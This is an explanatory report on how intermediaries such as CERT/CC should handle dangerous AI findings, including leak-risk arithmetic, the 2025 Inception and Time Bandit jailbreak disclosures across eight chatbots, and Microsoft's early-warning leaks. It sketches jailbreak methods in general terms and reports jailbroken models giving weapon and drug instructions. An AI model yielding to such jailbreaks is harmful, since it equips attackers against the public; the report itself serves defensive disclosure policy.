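# Trusted intermediaries for sharing knowledge of dangerous AI outputs

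## What is shared, why sharing is risky, and what an intermediary does

In AI safety, a trusted intermediary is a body that receives dangerous findings about AI models and controls what it passes on, to whom and when. The findings come from AI companies, government testers and outside researchers who probe the models for weaknesses. Others need these findings because a company cannot block an attack it doesn't know about. But a description of an attack also gives an attacker much of what they need, and it can leak from any organisation that receives a copy. People who work on software flaws, pathogens and nuclear weapons have faced the same problem for decades, and much of the thinking about how to handle it in AI borrows from their work.

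### Jailbreaks, hazardous prompts and harmful capabilities

AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests, and many add classifiers, which are separate models that sort prompts or outputs into allowed and dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards. Some jailbreaks work for only one kind of question. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so someone who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each request. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined, though for some models its experts needed more and more time to find them.

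A hazardous prompt is the exact text that draws out a dangerous answer. Anyone can paste a finished prompt, but a researcher can often describe the method behind it in general terms that help defenders and give a novice little to copy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) make roughly this distinction in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. They would let a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the signer to reveal what was learned, cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could still discuss their work at a high level after a fix or an agreed waiting period.

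A harmful-capability finding is evidence that a model can do something that could cause large-scale harm, whether or not anyone had to break a safeguard to see it. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) categorizes such "capabilities of concern" separately from jailbreaks. Its examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy. A company tries to block a jailbreak when it learns of one, but if it learns that its model can help design a weapon, it has to decide whether to release the model at all, and to whom.

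### Why one company's finding matters to the others

The same method often works on several companies' models, which learn from overlapping text and go through similar training. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, call such weaknesses "universal flaws". "Universal" here means that the flaw affects many systems, whereas a "universal jailbreak" is one that unlocks many kinds of request. The worst findings affect many systems and unlock many kinds of request. Longpre and colleagues also found that organisations receiving a report do not pass it on by default, so the finder has to notify each affected company separately.

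A weakness in a single model concerns everyone, because attackers can choose which model to use. In July 2026 FAR.AI, the safety non-profit that Gleave leads, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Strong safeguards at two companies do little for the public if a comparable model elsewhere can be jailbroken cheaply. Even with its stronger safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol was not immune, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks.

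Capabilities also spread from one developer's models to another's. *SoK* (2026), a November review of how well AI systems find and fix software flaws, compares Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had opened only to selected partners, with GLM 5.3, a model released four months later that anyone can download. In Anthropic's test, GLM 5.3 built complete working attacks on browser software in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Someone who finds an alarming ability in an unreleased model has therefore also learned something about what other developers' models will do within months.

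### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general problem an "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Falsehoods can also do damage, but his definition excludes them.

Several types of information hazard in Bostrom's catalogue apply to AI findings. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a capable person can work out the details, and sometimes merely showing that something is possible leads others to work on it. An attention hazard arises when someone points out especially potent information that is already public, which saves an adversary from having to search for it. A full jailbreak prompt is data, and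 the method behind it is an idea. Even a notice that a certain model is weak on a certain subject draws attention, so an intermediary that redacts the prompt removes only part of the hazard.

Attention hazards have historical precedents. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recalls that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) leaves out citations to dangerous material that is already public, on the ground that each link makes it easier for everyone to reach. Clumsy attempts to hide information also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

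The danger of a piece of information depends on who might use it and what they already have. Lewis and colleagues compare a weapon project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous, and any one piece matters less while many others are missing. A page of laboratory advice that would be trivial to a state programme could be just what a small group lacks.

### Fixable flaws and lasting hazards

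Security researchers publish software flaws fairly freely, usually after warning the maker. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why this tends to work. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. After that, the published details are of little use except against unpatched machines.

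A weapon recipe cannot be patched like a software flaw. Some viruses resist every attempt at a vaccine, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. The danger of such content does not fade with time, and Lewis and colleagues note that it can grow when a technique the recipe depends on becomes cheap.

Jailbreaks are mostly fixable flaws, though people disagree about how fixable they are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave hold that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. By their account, Google considers such repairs a matter of "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". An older analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that patches for machine-learning systems are often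 only partial and either cost money or reduce performance. AISI's test results partly support both views, since jailbreaks have become harder to find in some models but every system still had them. It seems that a company can fix a particular jailbreak, but new ones keep appearing. It can make these fixes only in models on its own servers, because nobody can recall the copies of a downloadable model.

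A single report often contains both a fixable flaw and a lasting hazard. To prove that a jailbreak works, a researcher attaches the model's answer, and if that answer is a correct set of weapon instructions, it remains dangerous after the flaw is fixed. The recipient would do well to separate the prompt from the answer on arrival, because the prompt needs protection only until the fix and the answer needs it indefinitely.

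### What an intermediary can do

An intermediary need not do all of the following jobs, and each asks for different skills.

- Receive reports, through a channel that outsiders can find and that keeps the contents secure.
- Verify them, by running the prompt again or asking a specialist whether the model's answer would work. A set of instructions can look expert and be wrong.
- Grade them, with a severity score, a rating on a published scale of how much danger a flaw adds.
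- Match without revealing, so that a company can learn whether it holds a known dangerous item while nobody shows the item to anybody. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file.
- Pass findings on to the companies that can act on them, often under an embargo, an agreed period of public silence while they prepare a fix.
- Decide who gets access, which can mean tiered access: different recipients get different parts of a finding according to their need and how well the intermediary has vetted them.

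Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse, an intermediary that takes in reports from many sources, grades them and sends them to everyone affected. Theirs would also pay finders from a fund that AI companies pay into, and publish statistics on how long each company takes to fix its models.

Some of these jobs conflict. Somebody at the intermediary has to read a weapon recipe to verify it, and one more person then knows the secret. Matching by hash avoids this but can only recognise items already identified as dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a vague mandate leads both to over-sharing, which overwhelms recipients with reports of little value, and to under-sharing, because nobody has settled who should receive what.

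### The arithmetic of leaks

Suppose that *n* recipients each get the same finding and that each leaks it with probability *p*, independently of the rest. One recipient keeps the secret with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them keep it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 2%, that comes to about 11% for 6 recipients and 64% for 50.

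| Chance that each recipient leaks | 6 recipients | 20 recipients | 50 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% | 11% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 26% | 64% | 92% |

The 2% is illustrative. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the same expression to model how long large conspiracies could last, counting accidental as well as deliberate leaks. An earlier paper by Grimes, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimates yearly leak rates per person from three secrets that came out: about 4 in a million for the American surveillance programme PRISM and for the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, and about 245 in a million for a scandal over FBI forensics. At the FBI rate, a company has a 2% chance of leaking a finding within a year if about 80 people can see it, while at the PRISM rate nearly 5,000 people would have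 to see it. These are rough figures from a few exposed secrets, and they leave out theft by hackers.

The chance of a leak depends as much on how long the material must stay secret as on the number of recipients. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking it per year, six recipients have about a 2% chance of a leak during a two-month embargo, 11% over one year, and 91% over twenty years. A group that can safely share a jailbreak until it is fixed may therefore be far too large for a weapon recipe, which must stay secret for much longer.

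Leaks can happen even when every holder means well, because the most optimistic one decides for all. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same formula to people who all want the best for the world but disagree about whether a release would do good. Here *p* is the chance that one of them wrongly judges a harmful release to be beneficial. If their errors follow a bell curve and the true value of the release is one standard deviation below zero, *p* is about 16%, and with only four holders the chance that at least one goes ahead is about one half.

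An intermediary can lower *n* by choosing recipients and *p* by vetting them. It can also send each recipient less, so that a leak reveals less. But the intermediary is an extra holder. If it has the same 2% chance of leaking, the risk of a leak with six recipients rises from 11% to 13%. It is also a more tempting target than any one company because it stores everybody's findings.

The formula leaves out three things that matter in practice. One is that leaks can be correlated. If fifty recipients keep their copies on the same badly protected server, one break-in exposes all of them. In the extreme case, the chance of a leak is 2% whether there are fifty recipients or one. A single mistake about that server's security would also make the estimate of *p* wrong for all fifty.

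The formula also omits the harm done by not sharing. With no recipients it gives zero, as if withholding information did no harm. Lewis and colleagues describe a case from 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no antitoxin existed, which limited the number of laboratories that could work on one. When other laboratories obtained the bacteria, their results contradicted the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins. The secrecy had delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it seemed. Similarly, if nobody warns a model's maker about a jailbreak, the harm falls on that model's users.

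Finally, somebody else may find the same thing independently. If there is a 50% chance of that during an embargo, telling six companies raises the total chance of exposure only from 50% to about 56%, and it lets all six prepare. AI has made rediscovery common in software. In April, the Linux maintainer Greg KH wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that different groups were reporting the same kernel bug within days of one another. By May the project's rules required people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. *SoK* cites a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the embargo ended. Rediscovery may be becoming common for jailbreaks too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave refer to tests that combined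 simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

The possibility that attackers will find a jailbreak on their own is a weaker reason to publish it than it may seem. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it. Even if expert attackers already have the jailbreak, an embargo can keep it from less skilled people until the companies have fixed their models.

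## How CERT/CC coordinated a jailbreak that affected many AI companies

People who find software flaws have been able to report them to an intermediary since 1988. In November of that year, the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled thousands of computers on the internet. The Pentagon's research agency responded by setting up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC practises coordinated disclosure, which means telling the affected companies about a flaw first and the public later, on an agreed schedule. In 2025 it applied this procedure to jailbreaks, including one that worked on chatbots from eight companies. Much of that case is on public record, so it is a fair test of how well a procedure built for software suits AI models.

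### From report to public note

CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* and the guidance that CERT/CC publishes alongside it describe roughly these steps:

1. A researcher reports a flaw. By doing so, the researcher accepts that CERT/CC has the final say over the coordination and over what appears on its website.
2. CERT/CC tries to verify the report and decides whether to take the case. It may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or because it lacks staff time.
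3. CERT/CC contacts the vendor, the company that makes the product. This starts an embargo, which by default lasts 45 days from the first attempt at contact. A vendor that never answers therefore can't hold up publication.
4. One or two weeks before the date, CERT/CC usually sends a draft of its public note to the vendor and the researcher for comment. It can still decide not to publish.
5. On the agreed date CERT/CC publishes the note, which explains the flaw and how to fix it or limit the damage. The vendor and the researcher often publish their own accounts too.

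CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows publication before or after the 45-day deadline if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if a fix requires a change to an established standard. CERT/CC also tells vendors that they can negotiate the date. Under the policy, the 45 days start with the initial report, but under the guidance for vendors they start with the first contact attempt, so the two deadlines differ by however long CERT/CC takes to check the report.

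By default, CERT/CC publishes a flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. Without that rule, a vendor could keep a flaw secret for years by not fixing it. CERT/CC (2000) announced the policy in October 2000 on Bugtraq, a mailing list for security researchers, and critics objected that it was too slow. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, argued in Government Technology that attackers "don't need 45 days", but conceded that people would blame CERT/CC whether it published or kept quiet. CERT/CC has kept the 45-day default ever since, despite great changes in the software industry.

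### What a CVE number adds

Along with the draft note, CERT/CC sends the vendor and the researcher a CVE number for the flaw. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that MITRE, an American non-profit, has run since 1999. The number gives everyone the same name for the flaw, so a hospital's technicians can check whether their scanning software looks for it, and two researchers can find out that they have reported the same thing. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* has a section on how such identifiers improve the response.

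A recent firmware flaw shows why a shared name helps. According to MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026), an unreleased Anthropic model and Google both found the 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, code that many server makers build into their firmware. Several manufacturers have to prepare fixes, which may take months. The manufacturers and their customers can use one number, CVE-2026-97631, to track the flaw as a single problem instead of several that look alike.

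An identifier also reveals almost nothing, which is useful when the information is dangerous. Two AI companies could ask each other whether they have fixed a numbered jailbreak without sending the prompt. This only works if both already know what the number refers to, so somebody has to give them the details once, through a secure channel.

### Two jailbreaks and eight chatbots

CERT/CC's first jailbreak case involved a single product. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), which CERT/CC published on 30 January, describes a jailbreak called Time Bandit. SecurityWeek reported that the researcher Dave Kuszmar found it.

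Kuszmar then reported a second jailbreak, Inception, which worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. Another researcher, Jacob Liddle, reported a different jailbreak that worked on all of these except Meta AI. CERT/CC covered both in a single vulnerability note, VU#667211, titled *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). Each jailbreak worked on different models with almost no change in wording, which CERT/CC took as evidence of a systemic weakness in popular AI systems.

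The vendors had very different amounts of time to prepare before CERT/CC published the note on 25 April 2025:

| Vendor | Date of notice | Days before publication | Published statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

The first five vendors had five days more than the default 45 before publication, whereas X had little more than a third of the default. CERT/CC gave no reason for the late notices. It may have learned only later that the jailbreaks worked on those two companies' models, or struggled to find the right person to contact. A flaw that many vendors share can have only one publication date, because attackers who read about it in one chatbot would know what to try on the others. If CERT/CC had given X the full 45 days, the other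 vendors would have had to stay silent until 23 May.

Microsoft does not appear in the vendor list, although CERT/CC named its Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks. Microsoft may have received a warning that the list omits, but the public record doesn't show whether every affected company heard about the problem.

CERT/CC described each jailbreak in a few sentences and left out the prompts. It explained that Inception relies on fiction and that Liddle's jailbreak starts with questions about how a model should decline to answer. It also named the general subjects that the jailbroken models would help with, such as controlled substances, weapons, phishing emails and malware, but published none of the answers.

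In Bostrom's terms, CERT/CC withheld the data and published the idea. Publishing the idea helps developers who were not on the list test their own models against the general method, but it also helps attackers somewhat. An experienced person may need only an afternoon of trial and error to turn the idea of a jailbreak into a working prompt, and CERT/CC's remark that the same wording works nearly everywhere suggests that the effort would be worthwhile. Withholding the data probably hinders novices most.

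CERT/CC judged the jailbreaks to be "of low severity on their own" and considered their reach across many systems the greater danger. It gave no numerical score for this. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks with partner organisations. Without some kind of scale, vendors have difficulty telling whether to treat a note like this one as urgent or routine.

### Did the companies fix it?

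In the note's only sentence about remedies, CERT/CC wrote that various affected vendors had provided statements and "have altered services to prevent the jailbreak". The vendor list below supports little of this claim, because CERT/CC recorded the status of six of the seven vendors as "Unknown" and added that it had received no statement from them.

The seventh vendor, DeepSeek, did send a statement, but it mentions no specific change. DeepSeek thanked CERT/CC and promised to keep improving its model's security. It argued that the model had made up the system prompt and internal parameters in the researcher's example, so no real information had leaked. It therefore classed the report as a traditional jailbreak rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability". The list marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception, but the main text of the same note includes it among the affected vendors.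 The label seems to reflect DeepSeek's opinion that a jailbreak is not a vulnerability, since the company's statement doesn't deny that the jailbreak worked.

The gap could have several innocent explanations. Vendors may have told CERT/CC about their changes privately and declined to publish anything. Microsoft, which is missing from the list, may have been one of them. Whoever wrote the sentence may also have relied on an informal assurance. Whatever the explanation, a business deciding whether to build a product on one of these chatbots can't tell which companies changed something, when they did it, or whether the change worked.

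The Time Bandit case had already shown that a vendor can respond to a report without fixing the problem. OpenAI thanked the researcher and said it was constantly working to make its models more robust, but SC Media, citing the news site BleepingComputer, reported around the same time that the jailbreak still worked. ChatGPT would delete the prompt from view and answer it anyway.

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an item on a Greek technology news site dated 5 December, describes a more serious complaint. A researcher had reported two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, and Anthropic had marked them "resolved". According to the item, exactly the same prompts worked again when the researcher retested Inception on Claude a few days before Anthropic's stock-market listing. The researcher thought that even a simple blocklist should have stopped them, and complained that Anthropic did not answer emails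 about the problem.

The Greek item links to *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. According to a summary by the news aggregator AInauten, the researcher in that article is Kuszmar, who found Inception. iGuRu.gr reports that in July the researcher and collaborators from Carnegie Mellon's CERT team described seven ways to jailbreak language models. The jailbreaks produced instructions for making firebombs and methamphetamine, and advice on setting up a uranium-enrichment plant.

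The evidence for the December claim is thin. It is one person's report of their own test, on a site that lists the author as "newsbot", and no public reply from Anthropic has surfaced. Claude has also gone through many versions since the spring of 2025, so "resolved" may well have been true when Anthropic wrote it, with the jailbreak working again on a later version.

The claim is hard to check partly because CERT/CC withheld the prompts. Only the finder, CERT/CC and the notified vendors have the original wording, so hardly anyone else can repeat the test. CERT/CC is well placed to repeat it because it has the prompts, does not sell a chatbot, and already includes monitoring after publication in its guide to coordinated disclosure. It could rerun each prompt whenever a vendor releases a new model and publish only the results.

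One failed attempt would not show that the jailbreak had been fixed, because models answer the same prompt differently from one attempt to the next. SC Media cites a report by the company Pillar Security that puts the average success rate of jailbreaks at about 20%. If a particular prompt succeeds that often, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so a tester who stopped there could declare a working jailbreak fixed. Getting that chance below 5% takes fourteen attempts, or about 300 if a partial fix has cut the success rate to 1%. An attacker with an automated script can easily make 300 attempts, so the tester has to make at least as many.

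### Patches, versions and victims

Part of the trouble with VU#667211 is that CERT/CC had to record it as a software vulnerability note. Such a note lists which versions of a program have the flaw and which version removes it. But a chatbot runs on the company's servers, and the company can change the model, its hidden instructions or its classifiers at any time without telling anyone. "Claude" and "Gemini" in the note are names of services, and the companies have replaced the models behind them several times since. Listing Claude as affected therefore means little without specifying the model, its safeguards and the date.

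A software fix is also more durable. Corrected code normally carries over into later versions. A company that trains a model to resist a jailbreak has to make sure the next model resists it too, and new training can weaken that resistance. Old jailbreaks do come back. SecurityWeek reported in early 2025 that testers had succeeded with "Grandma", an already well-known trick in which the model plays a grandmother. A classifier outside the model is easier to carry over, although an attacker can rephrase the prompt to get around it.

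Because of these differences, a vendor has to keep fixing a jailbreak rather than fix it once. It could keep every reported prompt in a permanent test set and run the whole set before each release. Instead of "resolved", it could then publish a dated result that the next researcher could check, such as the number of successes in 300 attempts on a named model.

The analogy also fails because a public note about a jailbreak does little to help the potential victims. When CERT/CC publishes a software flaw before a patch exists, the owners of vulnerable machines can disconnect them or turn off the faulty feature. This is a large part of the case for publishing after 45 days even without a patch. With a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the possible victims may never have used a chatbot. Someone who receives a phishing email can't protect themselves by reading about Inception. Businesses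 that build products on the models can add filters, but otherwise only the AI companies can act, and they have known about the jailbreak since the start of the embargo.

Publishing a note in such a case still has some value, mainly because it puts pressure on the vendors and warns developers who were not notified. But the pressure depends on the note specifying what each vendor has done. If a note lists six vendors as "Unknown" and also credits vendors in general with a fix, any of the six can claim credit for it.

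The procedure relies on vendors being able to fix the product within the 45-day embargo. For the downloadable models that DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral have released, the embargo is useful mainly for preparing the next release.

In the April 2025 case, two finders each made one report, and CERT/CC passed the findings on to at least seven companies in the United States, France and China. The process had faults, but a researcher acting alone would have found it difficult to reach all of these companies. CERT/CC still has this role, and FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues describe, can route reports to it.

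### When several people find the same flaw

Companies that are told about a flaw under embargo can leak it, and Microsoft has come to suspect security companies that it warned early of doing so. Other people can also find the flaw independently, as Greg Kroah-Hartman saw with Linux kernel bugs.

Clemens Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, reported the same pattern in April on oss-security, a public mailing list for open-source security. Independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw to Red Hat during the embargo. Another participant was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as trivially discoverable and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, arguing that such flaws should be considered already publicly known because a model will give similar answers to people who ask similar questions.

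CERT/CC knew about duplicate reports before language models made them common. Its *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists a second report of an embargoed flaw as one thing that can go wrong. The usual response is to bring the second finder into the same embargo. This is manageable with two finders, but each additional finder must also agree to keep quiet, and a finder who intends to attack won't report the flaw at all.

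A simple model shows how much the speed of rediscovery matters. Suppose that outsiders find flaws at a steady rate, and let *h* be the number of days after which there is an even chance that somebody else has found a given flaw. The chance of rediscovery during an embargo of *t* days is then

1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*)

| Even chance of rediscovery after | 7-day embargo | 45-day embargo | 90-day embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
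| 360 days | 1% | 8% | 16% |
| 90 days | 5% | 29% | 50% |
| 15 days | 28% | 87% or more | 98% |

The values of *h* are invented, since nobody has published a reliable figure for jailbreaks. But in the model, if AI makes rediscovery six times faster, an embargo has to be one-sixth as long to keep the same risk, so CERT/CC's 45 days would become about a week.

Some vendors can't work that fast. The EDK II flaw went unreported for 18 years until both Anthropic and Google found it, and the repair still has to pass through many server makers before it reaches machines in data centres. MadRobot does not give the interval between the two discoveries, so it is unclear whether the second fell within an embargo. Jailbreaks are better suited to short embargoes, at least for models on a company's own servers, because the company can update a classifier for all its users at once and leave the slower retraining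 for later. An intermediary could therefore set a short deadline for a first defence and a longer one for a lasting fix, and publish nothing about the jailbreak method until the second deadline.

Bachmeyer's conclusion goes further than Lang's evidence. The duplicates came from groups skilled enough to use a language model to look for flaws and willing to report what they found. Publication would also reach people who can use a finding but could not have made it, the group Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind. Rediscovery is a good reason to shorten embargoes and to warn every affected vendor on the same day. In the April 2025 case, X was notified 33 days after the first vendors, which is a long delay if others are likely to find the same jailbreak.

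### Dependence on one funder

The US government pays for much of this system. Menke (2000), in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*, described CERT/CC as funded by the Defense Department. The 2025 jailbreak note is labelled "Sponsored by CISA" (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security). CISA also pays MITRE to run the CVE catalogue.

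That arrangement nearly broke down while the embargo on Inception was still running. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the catalogue's board that its contract would expire the next day. If it had, MITRE could have stopped adding entries, leaving security teams worldwide without a common way to name new flaws. CISA extended the contract at the last moment, for eleven months. Several board members announced a CVE Foundation, a non-profit meant to end the catalogue's dependence on a single government. The catalogue continued after the extension ended, and the EDK II flaw received its number in 2026.

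The same funding scare would be worse at an intermediary that stores secrets. CVE entries are public, so others could have copied them and continued the work. A body that holds unpublished jailbreaks and the dangerous answers they produced can't hand its files to whoever volunteers. If its money ran out overnight, somebody would have to secure or destroy the material, and companies under an embargo would have nobody to decide when it ends. The intermediary would need an agreed successor and enough money in reserve to close down in an orderly way. Having more than one funder would also help, although the fund that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would get its money from the AI companies whose flaws the intermediary has to judge.

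## Microsoft's early warnings to security companies and the suspected leaks

CERT/CC sends its private warnings mainly to companies that have to repair a flaw, while Microsoft also warns companies that can't repair the flaw but can shield customers from it. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft gives makers of antivirus software, firewalls and similar products details of flaws in its own software shortly before the patches come out. Microsoft vets these companies and binds them by contract, but it has expelled one member over a leak and has investigated whether leaks preceded two large hacking campaigns.

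### How the early warnings work

Microsoft publishes most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. A patch reveals the flaw it repairs, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. TechCentral reported in 2021 that criminals and security researchers used to race each other to do this after every release. When Microsoft (2008) announced MAPP, it noted that attack code sometimes appeared within hours of a patch. With early notice, a member can prepare a signature, a pattern its product uses to recognise and block an attack, by the time the patch is released. The signature protects machines whose owners haven't installed the patch yet.

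Under Microsoft's current rules, an applicant signs an NDA and must sell products that actively protect Microsoft's customers. It can't sell attack tools, including those that companies use to test their own defences. It must disclose any duty to report flaws to third parties and show that it can keep the data secret until publication. Thirty days after each release, members tell Microsoft which flaws they built protections against. Microsoft decides on membership at its "sole discretion", according to its *MAPP Criteria*.

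In 2012, according to iTnews' *Chinese firm leaked RDP exploit code*, members received an explanation of each flaw, the steps that trigger it, advice on detecting it and a proof-of-concept file. Proof-of-concept code is a small working program that demonstrates a flaw. A defender can run it to check that a new signature works, and an attacker can turn it into a weapon. Microsoft now includes such code only occasionally, and how much notice a member gets depends on its tier:

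| Tier | Notice before the patch | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours, general information only | Companies under laws that make them report flaws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Newer members with no such duty |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced members that share threat data |
| Validate | By arrangement | Invited members that test Microsoft's guidance |

### The leak of 2012

In March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Two days later it learned that proof-of-concept code was public. Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012) that the details appeared to match what it had given MAPP members. The public code could crash a machine, but Microsoft knew of no code that could take control of one.

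Luigi Auriemma, the Italian researcher who had found the flaw, recognised his own work in a program on a Chinese website. According to PCR's *Microsoft fingers Chinese firm in RDP flaw leak* (2012), the program contained a data packet that he had built for his report. The packet inadvertently tied the leaked code to the report, but it couldn't identify the leaker because everyone who had received the report had the same packet. Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* reports that suspicion also fell on Auriemma and on the Zero Day Initiative, a business that had bought the flaw from him. Both denied being the source of the leak.

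In May, Microsoft's *MAPP Update* identified Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese firewall maker, as the source of the leak. Microsoft expelled DPTech after concluding that it had breached its NDA. Microsoft didn't explain how it had traced the leak or what DPTech had done, so outsiders can't tell whether DPTech passed the code on deliberately or lost it carelessly.

### The Exchange and SharePoint attacks

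Microsoft has not publicly attributed either of the later suspected leaks to a member. Around 18 February 2021, it told its top tier of members about a critical flaw in Exchange, its email server software, and it released the patch on 2 March. Many of the break-ins came on the last weekend of February, before the patch. TechCentral put the total at more than 60,000 email systems. Microsoft blamed Hafnium, a group it linked to the Chinese state. Its inquiry into a possible leak focused on at least two Chinese members, according to people familiar with it, and four members said they had given Microsoft logs of their network activity. A leak in February could explain why the attacks spread so fast, but not how they began, because the security company Volexity had seen attackers using Exchange flaws in January.

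The July 2025 attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, followed a similar course. Microsoft notified MAPP members of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, as Satter reported in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*, and released patches on 8 July. The security company Check Point saw the first attack on 7 July, against a major Western government, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors*. The attackers eventually breached more than 400 organisations, including the agency that designs and maintains American nuclear weapons.

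Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative concluded that "a leak happened here somewhere" (quoted in Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?*). He pointed out that the SharePoint attacks began before the patch and also got around it. Experts who spoke to The Wire China for *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) found it just as suspicious that several groups struck at once.

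All of this evidence is circumstantial. Someone had discovered the flaw in May, so others had two months to find it or steal it from another source. Even without a leak, an attack can get around a patch that is too narrow. Microsoft spoke of "multiple working theories on the cause" and wouldn't disclose the status of its investigation. Beijing denied any part in the attacks.

If a member did leak the SharePoint flaws, the notice dates suggest which tier it belonged to. The three MAPP notices went out 14, 5 and 1 days before the patch. SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* cites Childs for the two-week notice, and Microsoft's older rules gave the middle tier five days and new members 24 hours. Someone working from the last notice would have had only hours to prepare an attack for 7 July. A member with earlier notice is therefore the likelier source, but Microsoft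 hasn't revealed whether any Chinese company got earlier notice.

Even if all three leaks were real, MAPP members have kept secrets fairly well. TechCentral counted 81 members in 2021. With about that many members and some 200 monthly releases up to mid-2025, three leaks would be roughly one for every 5,000 times a member received a release. That is far below the illustrative 2% used in the earlier leak calculation. The true rate may be higher, because a spy who uses a leaked flaw sparingly may never be noticed.

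### Contracts and reporting laws

Microsoft can punish a company that breaks its NDA, but the company's own government may require it to disclose what Microsoft shared. China's rules on software flaws, in force since 1 September 2021, set a two-day deadline for reporting flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The rules can't explain the 2012 leak or the Exchange attacks, because both came earlier.

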